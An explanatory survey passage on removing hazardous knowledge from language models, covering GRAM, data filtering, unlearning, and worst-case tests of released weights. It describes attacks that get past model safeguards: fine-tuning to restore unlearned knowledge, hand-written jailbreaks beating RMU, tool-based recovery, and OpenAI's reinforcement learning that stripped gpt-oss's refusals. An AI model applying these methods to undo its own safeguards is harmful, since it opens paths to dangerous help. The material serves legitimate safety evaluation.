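GRAM's developers score a model by how well it predicts text on each subject. Differences in loss are hard to compare between subjects, because the same small improvement can take a few steps of training early on and thousands later. They therefore convert each loss into training time. A baseline model trains on all the data, and they fit a curve to its loss on each subject:

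loss = A × (s + s₀)^(−a)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and a are constants that make the curve fit. Reading the curve backwards turns any loss into a number of steps, and

compute ratio = (steps at which the baseline reaches the other model's loss) / (steps at which it reaches its own final loss)

If the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and the other model predicts virology as well as the baseline did after 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict virology equally well. The measure magnifies small differences in loss. If a were 0.1 and s₀ negligible, a ratio of 0.6 would correspond to a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's.

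The first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, were removable, and the other 44 formed the core. After removing topics, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model briefly on stories about the missing ones. These are the average compute ratios:

| Method | Core | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
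|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| Filtering | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.983 |

Filtered models score 0.780 on topics they never saw, because most of what helps predict a story about aliens is ordinary English. That score is a realistic floor for this test, much as a never-trained model's score would be for TOFU. The filtered models also improved by 0.09 after fine-tuning, so a rise alone is not evidence of hidden knowledge. MaxEnt's score rose further and ended close to that of a model trained on everything.

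Filtering and MaxEnt have the same core score, 0.961. The filtered models had never seen the forgotten topics, while the MaxEnt models had seen them and mostly kept what they had learned, so the core score doesn't distinguish between the two.

The same stories provide a direct measurement of entanglement. The researchers varied how often the core could learn from the removable topics:

| Share of these batches that update the core | Core | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
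|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

A model also learns general English from stories about aliens, so keeping those stories away from the core makes it modestly worse at other stories. Letting the core learn from every story improves it, but it then retains much more knowledge of the topics meant to be forgotten after deletion. Settings between these two extremes keep part of each benefit.

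### Real subjects and larger models

The second experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM's average scores were close to those of filtered models on the core, the retained subjects and the forgotten ones. Fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did.

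LoRA gave similar results. The researchers trained a model on general text only, then added a separate adapter for each restricted subject. If the labels are right, removing an adapter leaves a model that was never trained on that subject. GRAM did better when labels were missing. With only half the data labelled, its compute ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Those two methods trained the model on unlabelled virology as if it were general text.

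The fine-tuning attack was small. For each forgotten subject, it used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens in total, and trained on them up to 200 times. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 300 times as much text against their filtered models and trained on it twice. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

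They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared versions that kept virology but not the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. Core performance remained near the baseline, and the compute ratio on the forgotten subjects fell as the models grew. According to the researchers, the ratio fell because a small model mostly learns general language from any text, while a large one also learns the specialised content, which a model without the restricted texts cannot get elsewhere.

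The ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, but Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the forgotten capabilities in absolute terms.

Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but the attack used half a million tokens at every size. That is about 22% of the training text on each restricted subject at 50 million parameters and about 0.2% at 5 billion, so some of the improvement may reflect a relatively weaker attack. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each. GRAM's score on retained virology at 5 billion parameters was out of line with the rest, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they trained that model.

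These scores all measure how well a model predicts text. Better prediction usually goes with better performance on real tasks, but nobody has shown that a GRAM model without its virology module would be less useful to someone doing virology. Anthropic has not tested the method at the scale of its leading models or used it in any product, and it warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Nobody knows how well the separation would last when a developer turns such a model into an assistant.

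### Never learned or later removed

The filtered models show that a model can have intact skills without the target knowledge. They do not show that a developer could remove the same knowledge from an ordinary model with as little damage to its other skills. A model that never learns facts about viruses builds its other knowledge without them, so the entanglement premise could be true for unlearning even if it is false for filtering.

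In the earlier example, intact skills raised the probability of hidden biology from 50% to 75% because we assumed the skills would rarely stay intact if the biology were gone. In a filtered model, they usually would stay intact without the biology, so the case is closer to that of the single birth date, where intact skills hardly changed the probability. The same MMLU score can therefore be moderate evidence of hidden biology in one model and almost no evidence in another, depending on how the developer produced each model.

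Someone who has only the weights and the scores cannot see that history. They would need reliable records of the training data, or a relearning test that compares the model with a suitable never-trained one.

The examples of clean absence are also narrower than some abilities developers might want to remove. The models without hazardous biology were still trained on general biology texts, and the models without Lisp were trained on plenty of other code. None of these experiments produced a model that could not program at all but was otherwise as capable as before.

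## The hazard left when the knowledge is gone

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text had little or no knowledge of hazardous biology, but they could still read a passage about it and answer questions. Someone planning harm could use that skill. A model's residual hazard is the harm it could still help with after a developer has tried to remove the target knowledge, whether through hidden knowledge or general skills.

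Whether dangerous knowledge is still in a model's weights and whether the model could help with a dangerous task anyway are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Intact general skills are much better evidence that the model could help than that the knowledge remains. Inferring hidden virology knowledge from a good MMLU score requires the entanglement premise, which has many exceptions. To infer that a model with good reading comprehension could explain a virology paper, we only need to assume that it reads virology much as it reads other subjects.

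### Text from the user or a search engine

A language model can pick up a new concept or task from its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this limits even perfect unlearning, because a user can put the missing knowledge into the prompt. They write the result as

M(x) ≈ M̂(p + x)

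where M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one, x is a question about the target, and p is the text that the user adds. With a suitable p, the unlearned model answers as the original would have.

The main example uses six basic ideas: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer makes a model unlearn tigers perfectly, the model still has all six ideas because it needs them for cats and zebras. A user can then describe a big striped cat under another name and ask the model to reason about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove an idea such as "striped", and the model would then no longer understand zebras.

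This argument is purely theoretical and works best for concepts that follow from a short definition. For example, the definition of a tiger doesn't include how long tigers live, so a user who wants the model to use that fact has to find it first. The model contributes less as the user has to supply more of these facts.

O'Brien and colleagues had a separate language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in WMDP's forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the researchers put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well.

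The circuit-broken models kept their general skills but did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. The disruption that hides their own knowledge also interferes with reading hazardous text in a prompt, so in this test suppressing knowledge protected better than lacking it. Models with both safeguards also resisted, but no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

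The test shows only a small part of what a model might do with hazardous text, because finding an answer in one paragraph is much easier than combining many papers into a workable plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone with a search tool could read the results without a model's help. The ability to use supplied text can even help a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the company could store sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

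Agents, which are models that can use tools and take several steps on their own, can do the searching themselves. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, made a four-billion-parameter model unlearn facts about public figures and then gave it tools such as web search. These scores measure how much of the reference answers' wording the model reproduced:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
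|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Unlearned with NPO, then trained not to look up the target | – | 47.5 |

The unlearned model scored higher with tools than the original model had without them. This doesn't show that the unlearned model had hidden knowledge, because the tools could supply the answers. Some dangerous details may also be harder to look up than facts about public figures.

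The extra training in the last row used reinforcement learning to penalise both searching for the target and revealing it. It removed most of the gain from the tools, but the model's score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses the prompts and tools. Someone with the weights could also try to fine-tune the model to search again.

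### Working out what is missing

A model may be able to work out the missing knowledge from what it still has, without looking it up. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearned facts were often easier to recover with questions that needed several steps of reasoning than with direct ones. It attributes this to related knowledge that unlearning had left in place. But the facts themselves may also have survived, so the result doesn't show how much the models worked out from that related knowledge.

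Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, studied the question with 20 classic algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They made each model unlearn an algorithm and then gave it programming problems that called for it. A solution had to pass a set of tests within a time limit based on the speed of the target algorithm. The models could run code, and after a failure they received written feedback and tried again. These are the average success rates over 128 attempts per algorithm (per cent):

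| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. All 11 were among the 12 with low difficulty ratings, and no model recovered any of the six with high ratings. Some successes could be recall, because unlearning may only have hidden an algorithm. The researchers therefore treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to reinvent algorithms.

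The failures are also hard to interpret. In a separate test without any unlearning, Zhao and colleagues stopped models from writing an algorithm's name, and this alone lowered success by 19% to 39%. Some failures after unlearning may therefore come from losing a familiar cue. But the models could still program. Gemma never reinvented Strassen's method for multiplying matrices without an explanation, but it succeeded in 88.3% of attempts with one. A model that can't come up with an idea may still apply it once someone explains it.

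The unlearned models had only four to twelve billion parameters, and today's leading models reason far better, so these failures are a poor guide to what a stronger model could rebuild. Reinvention is also easier in programming, because a model can test each attempt immediately. Reasoning alone can't recover a random birth date or the many facts in biology that come from experiments. Better reasoning therefore adds more hazard when a model has to rebuild a method or a plan than when it needs an isolated fact.

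### Facts inferred during training

A model can also infer a fact that is missing from its training data and store it in its weights. Someone who searched the data for the fact would then wrongly conclude that the model had never learned it.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by numbers. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No training document identified "City 50337" as Paris. Afterwards, the model could name the city and its country and answer questions about the local food, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Its answers consistently beat a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses.

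In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from the results of individual tosses, or defined a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. But inference was unreliable for complex patterns, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions.

These experiments made the inference unusually easy. The training data contained 5,045 examples for each unknown place, all with the same label. The models also already knew about Paris and its location, so they only had to match it to a number. A filter for hazardous biology would probably leave much less evidence, and it would be more scattered.

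The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are a more realistic check, because they were trained on plenty of ordinary biology and still did no better than guessing on one of the stricter tests. At that size, scattered evidence did not restore much of the hazardous knowledge the test covers. GPT-4's advantage suggests that larger models may infer more, so a filter that works on a small model could fail on a large one trained on the same documents.

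### Does safety require removal?

Deeb and Roger argue for removing dangerous knowledge because no tester can try every attack. RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks, for example, but people later got past it with prompts they wrote by hand. If the knowledge is gone, the developer doesn't have to anticipate every prompt someone might write.

They also concede that safety may not require removing the knowledge. Making it hard to reach may be enough, and a model could in principle resist jailbreaks while keeping dangerous facts in its weights. They object that in practice it is difficult to measure how hard the knowledge is to reach, and that earlier tests had made models look more resistant than they were.

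After removal, an attacker can still get dangerous help from the model by teaching it the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but O'Brien and colleagues consider this a small number in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since collecting it might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous material may be harder to collect than the relatively harmless substitutes in WMDP.

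Both suppression and removal make dangerous help harder to get. The argument for removal is that this difficulty is less likely to suddenly disappear. If the knowledge is only hidden, one person may find an easy way to reveal it, and everyone else can copy the method. An attacker whose model has lost the knowledge has to get the information elsewhere. But teaching it to the model would also become much easier if someone published a good training set.

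Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They acknowledge that filters have limits, partly because a request can be harmful in some contexts and not others. Refusals can also leak information. If a model refuses to explain one chemical recipe, a malicious user learns that the recipe may be worth investigating.

How much protection a model needs depends on the kind of access people have to it:

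| Access | What an attacker can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A company's service | Write prompts, supply documents, connect tools | Filter requests, watch accounts, withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning through the service | Also train the model on chosen examples | Also screen the examples, repeat the unlearning, test the result |
| Public weights | Also change any weight or activation, with no limit on attempts | Nothing about copies that people have already downloaded |

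Suppression is much less dependable when users can fine-tune a model than when they can only prompt it, since fine-tuning on ten harmless texts was enough to undo most of RMU's effect. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it.

When a model's weights are public, its developer has to plan for many versions of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists changes people could make after release, including fine-tuning the model, rounding or deleting weights, and merging it with other models. It reports that current safeguards typically fail under these changes.

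### What an attacker would pay

Suppose an attacker needs a particular body of dangerous knowledge and always chooses the cheapest way to get it. All the costs here are invented:

| Route | Cost |
|---|---|
| Papers and paid experts, without a model | $20,000 |
| Papers and fewer experts, with a capable model that lacks the knowledge | $12,000 |
| Fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text | $500 |
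| Collecting data and teaching a never-trained model | $60,000 |

Before any release, the attacker pays $20,000. Publishing the unlearned model lowers that cost to $500. If the developer instead publishes a model that never had the knowledge, teaching it would cost $60,000, so the attacker uses it to read papers and answer ordinary questions, which lowers the cost to $12,000.

In this example, without the knowledge in the model, the attacker has to pay 24 times as much as with the unlearned model. But the price is still $8,000 lower than before the release, and that reduction comes entirely from general skills. Making the never-trained model ten times as expensive to teach would not change the reduction, because nobody would choose to teach it anyway.

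If another developer has already published a model that provides the same knowledge for $400, neither release makes that knowledge any cheaper to get. The marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available, is then zero by this measure. But small additions can accumulate. If ten releases each lowered the cheapest price by 10%, together they would bring it from $20,000 to about $7,000.

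If a model's weights are public, a group could also spend $60,000 teaching it the missing knowledge and upload the result for others to download for almost nothing. A cost that deters most individuals may therefore be too low if one determined group is willing to pay it and share the result.

Money is also an incomplete measure, because an attacker may need a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as information.

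### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI tried to estimate what an attacker could achieve with gpt-oss-120b before it published the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, who could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

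The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general skills. On one test of written answers about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what the model could do. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further on biology, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

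The biology training taught the model to use a web browser and drew on public and internal datasets, including new material designed to teach it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, the researchers trained another version on 264 hacking exercises. They compared both versions with o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, which the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

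The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of four biology tests and below it on the other three. The nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more tests. On these, the model did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 (a leading open model) with browsing. Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. Every version scored below o3 on the exercises, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints.

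According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High threshold in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI released gpt-oss.

This kind of test measures the remaining hazard, but not whether the knowledge was hidden. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. An ability that a model had all along and one that depends on web pages can be equally useful to an attacker, so a developer deciding whether to publish the weights has to consider both.

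OpenAI had also reduced the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, roughly halving several datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology. O'Brien and colleagues' much stricter filtering had a large effect, so halving the data may leave enough for a model to learn from.

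The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and didn't try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. These limits probably made the risk look too low, since a better attack might have achieved more. The estimate also becomes less reliable with time, because the weights remain public while fine-tuning methods and tools improve.

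Wallace and colleagues warn against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually reach the High threshold even if no single release made a large difference. They also expect that small open models may eventually reach that threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

Scale AI describes a related test, BioRiskEval, for open models that specialise in biology. It uses fine-tuning to find out whether an attacker could recover dangerous abilities, and it uses probes to check what knowledge a model's hidden layers already contain. Scale AI reports that both techniques can get past the models' safeguards.

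In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* called worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before any release of open weights. Ordinary tests only question the unmodified model, so they can show the minimum an attacker could get from it but not the maximum.
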